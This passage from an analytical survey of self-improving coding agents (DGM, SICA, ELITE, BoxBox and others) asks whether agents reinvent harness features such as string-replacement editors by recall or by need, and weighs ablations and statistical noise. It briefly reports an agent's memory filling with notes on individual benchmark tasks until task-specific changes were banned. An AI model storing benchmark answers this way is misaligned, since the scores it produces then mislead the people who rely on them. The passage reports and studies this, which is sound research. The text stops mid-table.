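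MGM's self-modifications mostly concern reading the required interface and checking the solution against it. HGM's run produced a wider mix, including test loops and new tools, but the mix also included matching existing interfaces. This overlap is modest evidence of convergence, because the two runs shared an initial agent, a model and a benchmark. The similarity among MGM's modifications is even weaker evidence, because its comparisons between lineages are designed to spread ideas.

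### Separate tracks for guidance and structure

HarnessCompass, a system by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, develops a harness's guidance and structure separately. In each iteration, one copy of the harness may change only its guidance and another only its structure. Both attempt the same tasks, and the one with the higher score becomes the base for the next version. A model then reviews the other copy's changes and adds those that seem useful and don't conflict with the base. If a written rule and a piece of code do the same job, the model keeps the code and deletes the rule.

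The system accepts this merged harness without first testing it, provided the winning copy beat the previous version. A bad merge therefore shows up only in the next iteration.

Every change must also avoid mentioning particular tasks, tests or functions, and code must do more than insert advice into the conversation. Code that only inserts advice relies on a guess about when the advice is relevant, so it may add it to unrelated tasks.

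The ban on task-specific changes matters especially for guidance, because answers are easy to store in text. In a run without the ban, the memory filled with notes on individual benchmark tasks, such as how to fix `django-13158`. With the ban, the memory contained general rules, such as tracing a wrong value to the function that produces it and fixing that function, or changing a shared function only if several callers have the same problem.

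However, it is doubtful that the revising agent invented these rules. The instructions that Zhang, Zhou and colleagues gave it include an example of a good rule, which is to fix a shared source of wrong values and to decide by counting how many parts of the program depend on it. The second rule closely follows that example, and the first resembles it.

The system evolved its harness on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, then attempted the other 450. It used GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning switched off, so the scores are lower than those AHE reached with the same model in its own experiments. Rows two to four each add one feature to the row above.

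| Version | 50 evolution tasks | 450 other tasks | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial harness, shell only | 54.0% | 51.6% | 0 |
| Ban on task-specific changes | 62.0% | 58.4% | 2 |
| Model's own reports of difficulties | 66.0% | 55.8% | 12 |
| Separate tracks, then merging | 66.0% | 60.4% | 5 |
| AHE | 63.0% | 54.7% | 20 |

The reports in the third row come from asking the model, after a failed task, what made the harness hard to use. The system keeps a complaint only if the record of the attempt supports it. These reports raised the score on the evolution tasks but lowered it on the others, a sign of overfitting.

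Separate tracks recovered 4.6 points on the 450 other tasks. The ban accounts for most of this improvement, since the result with the ban alone was only two points lower. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues don't report the gain from each track alone, so the experiment can't show whether guidance or structure contributed more.

The finished harness also helped Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rose from 70.0% to 73.8% on all 500 tasks. Its score rose 18.1 points on astropy and fell 10.5 points on pytest, but these repositories supply only 22 and 19 of the tasks.

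### Tools written during one task

Xia and colleagues built Live-SWE-agent, which writes new tools for each issue, on mini-SWE-agent, a shell-only harness of about 100 lines. They left the working loop alone and changed two pieces of text:

1. The initial prompt explains, with examples, how to create a tool by writing a script and running it. It also tells the model that a tool should help with the current task and need not be general.
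2. After every command, a short message asks the model to reflect on its progress and decide whether a new or improved tool would help.

Xia and colleagues found that the second change was needed to get tools that fitted the issue. They also argue against writing all the tools at the start, because an agent often discovers what it needs only after it begins investigating.

Some of the tools are general, such as the text search described earlier and an editor that can replace, insert or delete text. To replace text, the model gives a range of lines, the old text and the new. If the old text is missing, the tool prints a warning, whereas `sed` makes no change and still reports success. The code in Xia and colleagues' paper replaces every occurrence in the range, while DGM's `str_replace` requires a single match.

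Other tools fit only one problem. For an issue in Open Library, an online book catalogue, the agent wrote a program that displays files in MARC, a format for library records. Some of these files are binary, so ordinary shell commands can't show their contents in readable form. With the program, the agent could inspect the records that served as test cases.

The table compares Live-SWE-agent with plain mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, with the average cost per task.

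| Model | Without tool making | With tool making |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8%, $0.04 | 63.0%, $0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0%, $0.28 | 68.4%, $0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6%, $0.56 | 75.4%, $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2%, $0.46 | 77.4%, $0.48 |

Each gain is between 16 and 24 tasks out of 500. The smaller gains could be chance on their own, but all four models improved. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the tools from that of the repeated reminder to reflect, which could help even when the model writes no tool.

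Xia and colleagues also report 65.0% on a 60-task subset, compared with 56.7% for HGM, 53.3% for DGM and 50.0% for SICA. Those systems needed long self-improvement runs beforehand, 512 hours for HGM and 1,231 for DGM. But the comparison doesn't include mini-SWE-agent without tool making, so the lead could come partly from a better starting harness.

### Revising the harness in the middle of a task

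Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *BOXBOX*, let the agent interrupt its own work to change any part of the harness. The process has four steps:

1. The agent calls a tool named `boxbox()`, and a separate control program pauses the task.
2. The agent reviews the record of its work so far, looking for failures and repeated effort, and edits the harness if a change seems worthwhile.
3. The control program checks the new version and loads it. If this fails, it keeps or restores the old one.
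4. The task continues with the same conversation, files and terminal session.

The tasks come from PerfRace, a benchmark in which agents have four hours to make real software run faster without changing its results. The score is the speedup of the best correct version so far. All the agents used GPT-5.6 Luna and started from a simple terminal-based harness. Tan and colleagues ran each method three times on 50 tasks.

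| Method | Speedup | Model cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed harness | 1.44× | $23.22 |
| Harness evolved on other tasks, then fixed | 1.28× | $24.56 |
| Harness revised between attempts at the same task | 1.54× | $12.98 |
| BoxBox | 1.70× | $16.43 |

The harness evolved on other tasks did worse than the one that never changed. One reason was a check, added during training, that looked for the project's saved versions in a particular folder. On one test task, those versions were in a different folder, and the check blocked 473 submissions over nearly four hours. A tool made for the current task avoids this problem because the agent writes it for that task's files.

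A typical run had five reviews, which together used 2.1% of the four hours and 13.8% of the model cost. Tan and colleagues then removed one freedom at a time on 14 of the tasks.

| Version | Speedup | Model cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Complete BoxBox | 1.58× | $15.07 |
| Reviews every 30 minutes instead of on request | 1.51× | $21.58 |
| Edits limited to set parts of the harness | 1.35× | $16.07 |

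Being free to edit everything seems to matter more for speed than choosing when to edit, which mainly saved money. With only 14 tasks, the smaller difference in speedup could easily be due to chance.

### Common and specialised tools

Live-SWE-agent is a useful test of convergence because it starts every issue with the same bare harness and no archive. If it writes editors for two issues, it writes the second without access to the first. Its editors and search tools serve the same functions as those SICA and DGM added, although the interfaces differ. The example tools in its prompt may explain some of the resemblance.

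The agents in BoxBox also started with little more than a terminal, but none of the changes that Tan and colleagues describe in detail is an editor or a search tool. Most of them help the agent run and compare experiments. On FluidSynth, a program that turns musical scores into sound, the agent first made the command tool wait longer for slow jobs. It then wrote `benchmark_matrix`, which runs a series of labelled experiments and reports their timings. The detailed cases cover only a few of the 620 updates in the collection, so the others may include editors. Even so, these cases suggest that the task determines which tools an agent writes at least as much as the gaps in its starting harness do.

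One familiar feature, history summarisation, did reappear in a run on the simulation program Trixi. Requests had grown to about 145,000 tokens, so the agent made the harness summarise the history once it reached 64 messages, and again after at least 24 more. The harness already had a summariser, and the agent changed only its timing. DGM's agent wrote its summariser itself, so this is at most a partial second case of the same invention.

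Two BoxBox runs also converged on a method for comparing running times. In one, the agent was speeding up a C compiler and found a change that seemed to save 9.4% of the running time. The difference almost disappeared when it alternated runs of the old and new versions, and the agent built this alternating comparison into its timing tool. In the other run, on a program for attesting text, the agent had similar trouble with noisy timings and adopted the same method as a rule in its prompt. The two agents had the same model and initial harness but did not share an archive.

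## Why self-improving agents reinvent features of human-designed harnesses

Agents in separate runs have added partial editors, test runners and patch checks, all of which people had already built into coding agents. These features may simply be what coding with a language model requires. The argument for that conclusion has four steps:

1. Separate runs added the same features.
2. The initial agents lacked these features.
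3. Nothing in the set-up pointed the agents towards them.
4. The work itself must therefore call for them.

If the argument holds, self-improvement runs are useful evidence about harness design. Engineers copy from one another, so a feature can be common in human-designed harnesses without being necessary. An agent that starts without the feature and rediscovers it would be independent evidence that the feature is needed.

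But the resemblance could have several causes:

- All harnesses work under the same limits. A model can only write text, its context window is finite, and every token costs time and money, so retyping a long file is a poor way to fix one line.
- The model may be reproducing a design from its training data, which is recall rather than invention.
- The initial agents may have had the same gaps, which invite the same repairs.
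- Prompts, tool descriptions and benchmarks may have steered the agents towards particular features.

The features would be a requirement of the work in general only if shared limits explain why agents reinvent them. The agents may instead have learned the features from their training data, which contains many human-designed harnesses. Biologists face a similar problem when two species have the same trait, because both may have inherited it from a common ancestor.

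### How independent the runs were

The best example of convergence is partial editing, which SICA and both DGM runs added. The three runs were not fully independent, though. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the self-modifications in DGM and most of those in SICA, and OpenAI's o1 proposed the features in both DGM runs.

Statisticians have a formula for how much information such related observations contain. If $n$ observations have an average correlation of $\rho$, they are worth about

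$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With three runs and a correlation of 0.8, that is 1.15 observations. With a correlation of 0.2, it is 2.1. Nobody has measured the correlation for these runs, but the shared model makes a high value plausible.

The claim that the initial agents lacked these features is also somewhat overstated. DGM's starting code on SWE-bench already contained the parts for testing and comparing patches, and every initial agent had a shell. Partial editing and partial viewing are therefore the clearest additions.

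### Cues in the prompts and benchmarks

DGM's agents had several hints about which features to add. The editor's description listed partial edits and partial viewing as unsupported, and Claude saw that description during every task because the harness sends tool descriptions to the model with each request.

When Zhang and colleagues prompted o1 to diagnose failures, they gave better or new tools that work in any repository as their example of a general improvement. They also told it that the agent should try to write its own tests. For Polyglot, they added an instruction to consider whether to improve a tool or edit the workflow in `forward`, the agent's main function. All four published changes in the best lineage from that run concern the editing tool or the workflow around `forward`.

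These hints are fairly general. They don't mention string replacement, and o1 could have proposed many other tools. Still, something in the set-up probably pointed towards a better editor.

SICA's set-up also pointed it towards features found in human-designed harnesses. The instructions for its coding sub-agent began with advice not to write whole files in one go, although its only editing tool worked that way. Two of its four benchmarks tested file editing and symbol location, the same tasks its new tools handled. In the self-improvement session that Robeyns and colleagues reprint, a sub-agent looked up the best and worst benchmark problems before recommending a feature, so poor benchmark results could influence what the agent built next.

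A second SICA experiment shows how much the tools an agent invents depend on its benchmarks. Robeyns and colleagues ran the system on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They label five additions in that run, none of them an editor or a search tool: a geometry specialist, an independent maths verifier, a symbolic calculator, a tool for cross-checking mathematical answers and a component for systematic reasoning.

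The scores in that experiment hardly improved. The reasoning model o3-mini scored 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA on its own, while the complete initial agent averaged 76% across the two. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the added components interrupted the reasoning of a model that was already good at these problems.

DGM's agents also developed different features when the objective changed. In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues scored agents on how well they handled made-up tool calls, and the agents developed ways to detect and correct them.

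These experiments support part of the argument from convergence, since the agents did respond to their tasks. They also show that the researchers' choice of tasks determines which features look universal. For example, if SICA had attempted only maths problems, its inventions would suggest that a good harness needs a symbolic calculator.

### Anthropic's text editor tool

The best evidence for recall is the resemblance between DGM's editors and one made by Anthropic. Anthropic released its text editor tool, `text_editor_20241022`, on 22 October 2024, the same day as the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that DGM used. DGM's runs must have taken place after that, and Zhang and colleagues give 16 April 2025 as the time of writing.

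| | Anthropic, October 2024 | DGM on SWE-bench | DGM on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing some lines | `view_range` | `view_range` | `view_range` |
| End value of -1 | rest of the file | rest of the file | no special meaning |
| Replacing text | `str_replace` | `str_replace` | `str_replace` |
| Old and new text | `old_str`, `new_str` | `old_str`, `new_str` | `old_str`, `new_str` |
| Several matches | refuses the edit | refuses the edit | refuses the edit |
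| Inserting text | `insert`, with `insert_line` and `new_str` | – | `insert`, with `insert_line` and `new_str` |
| Undoing an edit | `undo_edit` | – | `undo_edit` |
| Overwriting a file | not offered | removed | kept |

The Polyglot agent ended up with every command and parameter of Anthropic's tool, plus the old `edit` command for overwriting files. It even used the name `new_str` for inserted text, although an insertion doesn't replace an old string. Those commands included `undo_edit`, which Anthropic dropped from the 2025 version for its Claude 4 models, so the agent's editor matches the 2024 version. The SWE-bench agent had only three of Anthropic's commands, `view`, `create` and `str_replace`.

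So many identical names are unlikely to be a coincidence. Suppose a designer who had never seen Anthropic's tool could choose from ten equally natural names for each of five things: the line range, the replacement command, its pair of parameters, the insertion line and the undo command. The chance of matching all five would be 1 in 100,000. In practice some names are more natural than others, and one choice influences the next, so the real chance is much higher, though it would still be small.

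The Polyglot agent later changed `insert` to put new text after the numbered line, which also matches Anthropic's rule. But Anthropic's tool accepts line 0 to insert text at the top of a file, and the agent's version still rejected it. This difference looks more like the result of imperfect memory than of copying the code.

#### A starting editor with Anthropic's wording

DGM's initial tools may have aided recall considerably, because much of the editor's description matches Anthropic's almost word for word. In both, for example, `view` "lists non-hidden files and directories up to 2 levels deep", and shortened output is marked "response clipped". DGM's shell tool also shares much of the wording of Anthropic's, including the tip about printing lines 10 to 25 with `sed`.

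The most likely explanation is that Zhang and colleagues started with Anthropic's tools and reduced the editor to whole-file operations, and the agents then restored most of the missing features. If the model's training data included the full editor, the reduced version would have been an unusually strong cue for what had been removed, and language models are good at completing familiar interfaces.

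SICA is a useful comparison because it used the same version of Claude with different tools. Its initial tools had names such as `open_file` and `overwrite_file`, and the model called them in a different format. The known names of its later editors, `SmartEditor` and `diff_patch_edit`, don't resemble Anthropic's. The need for partial editing, or a general memory of such editors, was apparently enough for Claude to build one again. The particular names in DGM seem to have depended on the wording of the initial editor or on o1.

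#### The route through o1

o1 complicates the story of Claude remembering its own developer's tool. Its proposal for the SWE-bench agent already named `str_replace`, `old_str` and `new_str`, so Claude implemented an interface that an OpenAI model had specified.

The proposal also resembles Anthropic's description in referring to consecutive lines. Anthropic's description asks for one or more of them. The proposal states that the old text "must match consecutive lines uniquely" and that the new text contains the revised lines. String replacement works equally well on half a line, and the code that Claude wrote doesn't require complete lines, so the detail makes sense mainly as a leftover from Anthropic's wording.

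It is unclear where o1 got that wording. OpenAI lists o1's knowledge cutoff as October 2023, a year before Anthropic released the tool, although later stages of training may have included newer material. The name could also have come from Claude. If Claude called `str_replace` on an editor that lacked it, the failed call would appear in the log that o1 received. Zhang and colleagues promised to release the full logs, which would show whether this happened.

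### Selection and familiarity

The tools could still be useful even if the models recalled them. Agent 24, which introduced `str_replace`, scored well on DGM's benchmark and had many descendants. On this view, the models recall candidate tools, and benchmark scores determine which ones last.

This is a fair reply, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the original argument. Selection can only compare the options that the models propose, so it can show that string replacement beats overwriting whole files, but not that it beats an editor based on line hashes or syntax trees if no agent ever builds one.

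Selection also acts on whole agents, so a feature can survive because of what came with it. For example, the Polyglot agent's new editor commands were all added in one self-modification. If string replacement raised the score, the other commands would have survived too, even if they were useless. Geneticists call this effect hitchhiking when a neutral gene spreads because it lies next to a beneficial one. The survival of `undo_edit` is therefore very weak evidence that a coding agent needs an undo command.

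A familiar tool may also work better because the model trained on it. Anthropic probably trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet to use the editor it released on the same day as the model. If so, Claude might make fewer mistakes with `str_replace` than with an equally good tool with a different name. Grok 4's trouble with OpenAI's patch format is some evidence for this.

If familiarity matters, recall and usefulness can both explain the feature, since the tool is useful partly because the model remembers it. The feature would then reflect what this model needs, and a model with different training might do better with something else. This explanation fits DGM's SWE-bench run better than its Polyglot run, in which OpenAI's o3-mini rather than Claude solved the tasks.

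Similar explanations could apply to human harness designers, who recall tools they have used and prefer conventions that models already know. DGM's initial editor is an example, so human-designed harnesses also agree partly because they draw on the same earlier tools.

### Self-improvement without benchmark scores

A more direct way to study selection is to remove it. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, describe a system called ELITE that never tests its agents on benchmark tasks during the run. It starts from DGM's initial harness, and each of its ten rounds has five steps:

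1. The model reads the harness's source code and a short history of earlier changes, then proposes seven different improvements.
2. Seven copies of the agent each implement one proposal.
3. Scripts reject any copy that doesn't compile, can't load its tools or has changed files it shouldn't.
4. The agent reviews summaries of the remaining changes, reads the most promising ones in full, and writes a compatible selection of them into a single new version.
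5. More scripts check that the new version can call tools and finish a simple run. If it can't, the old version stays in place.

The model still chooses among features in step 4, but by reading code instead of comparing scores. In one run that Ren and colleagues examined, it used the main idea from 25 of 41 eligible proposals.

#### What the agents added

Separate runs used DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.7-Plus, so neither Claude nor o1 took part. The published case studies include the following additions.

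| Model | Addition | Earlier counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Exit codes and complete output from shell commands | Many human-designed shell tools |
| DeepSeek | A review of the patch before the attempt ends | DGM's patch check |
| Qwen | Replacement of an exact piece of text | DGM's `str_replace` |
| Qwen | Tolerance of differences in trailing spaces | Aider's repair of imperfect edits |
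| Qwen | Syntax checks on Python and JSON files | SWE-agent's syntax check |
| Qwen | Test discovery, and a choice of tests based on the changed code | DGM's test runner on Polyglot |

The agent in the Qwen run must have added exact text replacement before the eighth round, because the parent agent in that round could already do it and the initial editor couldn't. A variable in the later editing code is called `old_text` rather than `old_str`, which hints that the feature reappeared without the Anthropic names. But the variable may be internal to the tool, so it doesn't show what the model had to type.

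These cases strengthen the first step of the argument. Two models from different developers added features with the same functions as DGM's, so Claude's habits can't be the whole explanation.

Some additions look like ordinary fixes for visible gaps. Ren and colleagues tested the DeepSeek agent's shell tool on a command that printed 100,000 lines and then failed with exit code 7. The parent version timed out. One proposed change added exit codes, another made the tool read output continuously, and the combined version returned all 100,000 lines and the exit code. A programmer who read the original tool's code could have spotted both problems without knowing any other harness.

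Combining changes also gave the agent a chance to correct them. One of the seven Qwen proposals accepted a replacement even if the old text only resembled something in the file. When told to replace `timeout_s`, which didn't exist, it changed `timeout_ms`. The merged version ignored only differences in trailing spaces, so it rejected that edit. It also reported syntax errors after writing a file but, unlike SWE-agent, didn't undo the faulty edit.

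Even without a benchmark, ELITE's agent got cues from its initial task prompt, which told it to run targeted tests and to check that its patch was non-empty, relevant and free of accidental files. The patch review made the patch check a fixed step. On a task from NodeBB, a program for running web forums, the review removed three leftover database files that had added 15,710 lines to the patch.

The test tools also had a predecessor in the parent agent, which already asked a model to find the tests. The Qwen agent replaced that request with a scan of the files. A later version selected tests that mention the changed modules, and on one task it chose 2 of 176 test files. The instructions for combining changes, however, discouraged adding several full passes over a task, so a lack of repeated attempts in ELITE would be weak evidence about whether agents need them.

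#### What the scores say about selection

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with DGM and HGM, both of which used scores on 60 SWE-Bench Pro tasks to guide their search. They then tested the finished agents on those tasks and on 50 tasks each from SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot. The table gives the results with DeepSeek. The last four rows are variants of ELITE.

| Version | SWE-Bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
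|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| Benchmark picks one of seven changes | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% |
| Model picks one of seven changes | 83.3% | 68.0% | 64.0% |
| One change per round, no choice | 81.7% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| ELITE without the checks by scripts | 59.4% | 51.3% | 45.3% |

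ELITE came within three points of DGM and HGM on SWE-Bench Pro, even though both searched on the tasks used for the final score. On the other two benchmarks, DGM and HGM scored about the same as the initial agent, while ELITE gained 9.3 and 5.3 points. With Qwen, ELITE also trailed on SWE-Bench Pro, rising from 33.3% to 45.6% compared with DGM's 50.0% and HGM's 48.3%, but it scored highest on the other two benchmarks.

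Choosing changes by their SWE-Bench Pro scores improved results on that benchmark. The version that tested seven changes on 30 SWE-Bench Pro tasks each round and kept the best reached 91.7%, solving five more tasks than the version in which a model chose. However, the version that used test scores did worse than ELITE on the other two benchmarks, which suggests that some of its gain was specific to SWE-Bench Pro. Each of these variants had only one run, and one task is worth about two points, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

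A simpler kind of selection, using scripts to reject broken agents, was essential. Without it, the average result fell below the initial agent's on all three benchmarks. So these runs needed to test whether a new harness worked at all, but not how well it solved benchmark tasks.

Ren and colleagues later tested all seven changes from the first successful round on the 60 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. Six scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, up from 60.0%, and one scored 3.3%. When most proposals help and the rest fail badly, a crude filter is enough for most of the selection. The six supposedly different changes brought oddly similar gains, though, so some of the improvement may have come from something they had in common.

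DGM's own experiments on selection had a very different result. When Zhang and colleagues always modified the latest working agent, whatever its score, performance on SWE-bench rose only from 20.0% to 23.0%. The closest ELITE variant, which made one change per round without selection, rose from 60.0% to 81.7% on its benchmark. The benchmarks, checks and starting scores differ, so the gap could have several causes. One possibility is that the 2026 models propose better changes and break the harness less often, in which case selection would matter less as proposals improve.

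#### What remains unexplained

ELITE weakens the argument that selection explains convergence. The Qwen agent added exact replacement and kept it without any benchmark score showing that it was useful. Either the model recalled the feature, or it read the whole-file editor and worked out what was wrong with it.

The experiment can't separate these two possibilities, and the later date makes recall more likely in some ways. Models released in 2026 could have learned from many more published harnesses than Claude 3.5 Sonnet could. Zhang and colleagues had also published DGM's starting code and its best changes in 2025, so the training data for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.7-Plus may include the improvements DGM made to this harness. Their developers may also have trained them on coding tasks with similar tools, in which case some of the selection happened before the run began.

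Ren and colleagues attribute ELITE's progress to the model's programming knowledge and its access to the source code. That seems right, but programming knowledge includes both understanding why whole-file edits are wasteful and remembering how other people avoided them.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

A good test would change one possible cause and keep the others fixed. The table lists what the two main explanations predict for several such changes.

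| Change to the experiment | If the work calls for the feature | If the model recalls it |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the initial editor so that it no longer resembles Anthropic's | Partial editing returns under varied names | `str_replace` and `old_str` return |
| Supply a good partial editor with an unfamiliar interface | Agents mostly keep it | Agents replace it with string replacement |
| Use only short files, in the tasks and in the harness | Few agents build a partial editor | Agents build one anyway |
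| Use a language that stores programs as trees instead of text | Agents build a tree editor | Agents build a text editor first |
| Use a model trained only on text from before coding agents existed | Agents still build a partial editor | Agents rarely do |

The easiest test is to reword the initial editor without changing its behaviour. Researchers could rename `view` and `create` and remove the borrowed sentences and the list of unsupported features. A second version could restore only that list, to measure the hint's effect. If both versions still led to `str_replace`, the name would have to come from the model's training rather than the prompt.

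DGM's Polyglot run comes close to the test with short files. Most of the exercises are small enough to rewrite in full, but the agent still built a complete tool for partial edits, which somewhat favours recall or steering. However, the agent also had to edit its own harness, whose main file was several hundred lines long, so it had some use for the tool.

An unfamiliar programming language that stores programs as trees would test how far the agents adapt, because the usual text editor would be a poor choice for it. An agent that worked out its needs from the task should notice this sooner than one that relied on memory. An unfamiliar language stored as text might reveal little, since string replacement works on any text. The model would first need enough documentation and practice to write working programs, because poor performance in the new language could make the result hard to interpret.

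Experiments with other models are harder to interpret, because most models learn from much the same public code. Agreement among DeepSeek, Qwen and Claude is better evidence than agreement among three Claude runs, but all three models could have learned from the same harnesses. A model trained only on text that predates those harnesses would avoid this problem, but it would have to be good enough to modify a harness, and it would be expensive to train.

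Ren and colleagues have already tried a different initial agent, running ELITE on mini-SWE-agent, the small shell-only harness, with Claude Opus 5.5. Its score rose from 71.7% to 83.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, from 70.0% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 72.0% to 78.0% on Polyglot. To judge convergence, the agent's code would be more useful than its scores. If it also built a string-replacement editor, it would have done so without DGM's cut-down version as an example. Even then, the editor could have come from a memory of Anthropic's tool, since the model was again a Claude.

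A separate experiment could measure how much familiar tool names help a model. Researchers would rename a finished agent's commands and parameters throughout, for example from `str_replace` to `swap_passage` and from `old_str` to `source_passage`, without changing what they do, then test both versions on the same tasks with several models. If Claude did worse with the new names and other models did not, its training on Anthropic's interface would be a likely reason.

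The number of runs has been the main obstacle so far. DGM's SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, so most groups could not afford to repeat it ten times for each condition. An ELITE run with DeepSeek took about five hours and cost about $8. At that price, ten runs for each of eight conditions would cost roughly $640, and researchers could compare the resulting tools by reading the code, without running a benchmark.

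## Which inventions produced the measured gains

DGM's score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 30 points over six published self-modifications, and SICA's rose by 36 points over 14 iterations. Neither paper measures how much each new tool contributed. Some of the gain may also come from luck, picking the best of many versions, or a time limit that rewarded speed.

### Four kinds of evidence

- A score before and after a change shows whether the agent as a whole improved. It can't separate the change from chance or from anything else that changed at the same time.
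- Removing one component from the finished agent, an experiment known as an ablation, shows what that component adds when all the others are present. A useful component can look useless here if another one does the same job.
- Adding one component to the initial agent shows what it can do alone. A useful component can look useless here if it depends on another one.
- Testing the finished agent on another benchmark shows whether the gain extends beyond the tasks on which the agent evolved. It doesn't show which component was responsible.

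Removal and addition can give opposite answers. Take the earlier example of an agent that solves 35% of tasks in one attempt:

| Agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 35% |
| One attempt, with a selector | 35% |
| Three attempts, random choice | 35% |
| Three attempts, with a selector | 51% |

Adding either feature to the initial agent doesn't raise its score, but removing either from the finished agent lowers the score by 16 points. By contrast, when two checks catch the same mistakes, adding either one alone raises the score, but removing one from the finished agent doesn't lower it.

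The Shapley value is one way to divide a shared gain among components. It averages each component's contribution over every order in which an engineer could add them. Here it gives 8 points each to the extra attempts and the selector. Calculating it requires testing every combination of components, which means 64 agents for six components.

### Chance and the best of many versions

If an agent has probability $p$ of solving each of $n$ tasks, the standard error of its score, or the typical size of the random error, is

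$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For an agent that solves half of 50 tasks, this is about 7 points. With 200 tasks it is 3.5 points.

When researchers compare two versions on separate sets of 50 tasks, the difference has a standard error of about 10 points, because both scores vary. Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the error, because a hard task is hard for both. If the two versions get different results on 12 of the 50 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{12}/50$, or 7 points, so a gap of 10 points could easily be due to chance.

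*AT-AT* accidentally measured this noise. One optimiser in its comparison returned a set of customer-service tools unchanged, yet the score fell by 0.92 points, even with 30 attempts per task.

Picking the highest score biases the result upward, because the top-scoring version was probably lucky as well as good. Among 10 equally good versions, the best score is on average about 1.5 standard errors too high, and among 40 it is about 2.2 too high.

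In DGM's Polyglot run, the best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 exercises used during the search but only 30.7% of the full set of 225. The initial agent scored 14.0% and 14.2%, so the gain shrank from 24.0 points to 16.5, and the 50 exercises don't seem to have been easier in general. Luck may not be the only reason for the drop, since the agent's self-modifications responded to failures on those same 50 exercises and may have suited them especially well.

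Repeating the whole run doesn't remove the bias from selecting the best agent. DGM's three Polyglot runs averaged 40.7% with little variation, but each score came from the best agent in its run.

### Experiments on DGM's search

Zhang and colleagues' ablations changed how the system searched for better agents but did not change the tools. The table's Polyglot scores come from the 50-exercise subset. The last column shows the share of generated agents that could still edit code in the SWE-bench runs.

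| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Working agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Always modifies the top scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% | – |
| Initial agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |

The version in which the initial agent writes every change comes closest to a test of the tools. The agent's descendants receive new features as usual but never use them to modify themselves. This version still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench, so much of the improvement didn't require agents to use their own inventions for self-modification.

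The remaining 11 points may partly reflect better self-modification. An agent that can replace a few lines should break its own code less often than one that has to overwrite whole files, and the complete DGM did produce more working agents. But the version without an archive had the same low share of working agents, even though its agents used their own new tools. That version hardly improved, though, so its tools may not have been very good.

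On Polyglot, the ablations' scores fall well outside the variation among DGM's three runs, which had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The SWE-bench comparison is less certain because Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs on that benchmark. The complete run also cost more than twice as much as either the run without self-improvement or the run without an archive.

Of the 80 generated agents, 51.3% kept basic editing ability and the other 39 lost it. The published inventions come from a lineage that survived, so they make the typical self-modification look better than it is. Some of the failed agents may have tried similar tools.

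#### Scores along the best lineage

If the published changes are in chronological order, the score in the SWE-bench lineage rose from 20.0% to 40.5% over the first three, which were the patch check with retries, viewing by line range, and string replacement, introduced by Agent 24. It then rose to 50.0% with the history summariser, the choice among candidate patches, and the inclusion of earlier patches in the prompt.

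About two thirds of the gain, 20.5 points, came with the first three changes. That increase is more than four standard errors, so chance can't explain it. The later increase of 9.5 points is about two standard errors and much less certain. These are still before-and-after comparisons, and they can't show how much each of the first three changes contributed.

#### The missing ablation

Zhang and colleagues don't report how an agent performs with a single tool removed. Testing this on Polyglot would be cheap. They estimate that 60 exercises cost about $5 with o3-mini, so all 225 would cost about $19 per agent. The best lineage has four published changes, so testing all 16 combinations would cost roughly $300, or somewhat more because better agents cost more to run.

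The full set is also large enough to detect a moderate effect. If removing a feature changed the result on 15% of the exercises, the standard error of the difference would be 2.6 points, and a loss of 5 points would be about twice that. The main obstacle is that some changes build on earlier ones. For example, removing the first version of the test runner would break the code that extends its report.

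### Transfer between DGM's benchmarks

The best agent from the SWE-bench run raised the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 28.9% (32 to 65 exercises). The gain is nearly four standard errors. Picking the best of many versions can't have inflated it, because the agent had not attempted Polyglot during its evolution. The best agent from the Polyglot run itself solved only four more exercises than this agent.

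The language-specific test parser and the undo command may have added little on Polyglot, since an agent without them did almost as well. Both agents have an editor for parts of a file, and both make several attempts and choose among them.

In the other direction, the best Polyglot agent raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%. That is nine more tasks solved out of 200, a difference of about one standard error, so the true gain could be zero.

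The Polyglot agent also had string replacement, so this result casts doubt on the idea that string replacement produced most of DGM's gain on SWE-bench. However, the Polyglot agent kept the command for overwriting files, and the model may have continued to use it. Its test runner was built for small exercises and may have failed on large repositories, which would have made its repeated attempts useless or harmful. It also lacked the check for empty and test-only patches. Any of these differences could explain the result, but the result still suggests that the editor alone wasn't enough.

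Zhang and colleagues also ran DGM on only the Python exercises in Polyglot and then tested the resulting agent on the other languages. The agent did about as well on those languages as one evolved on all six, and much better than the initial agent. Most of the improvement was therefore not specific to Python.

### SICA's scores on SWE-bench Verified

SICA has one score for each iteration, which makes it tempting to credit each rise to the latest change. The scores fall into three groups:

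| Iterations | Scores, in order | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 17%, 14%, 17%, 22% | 17.5% |
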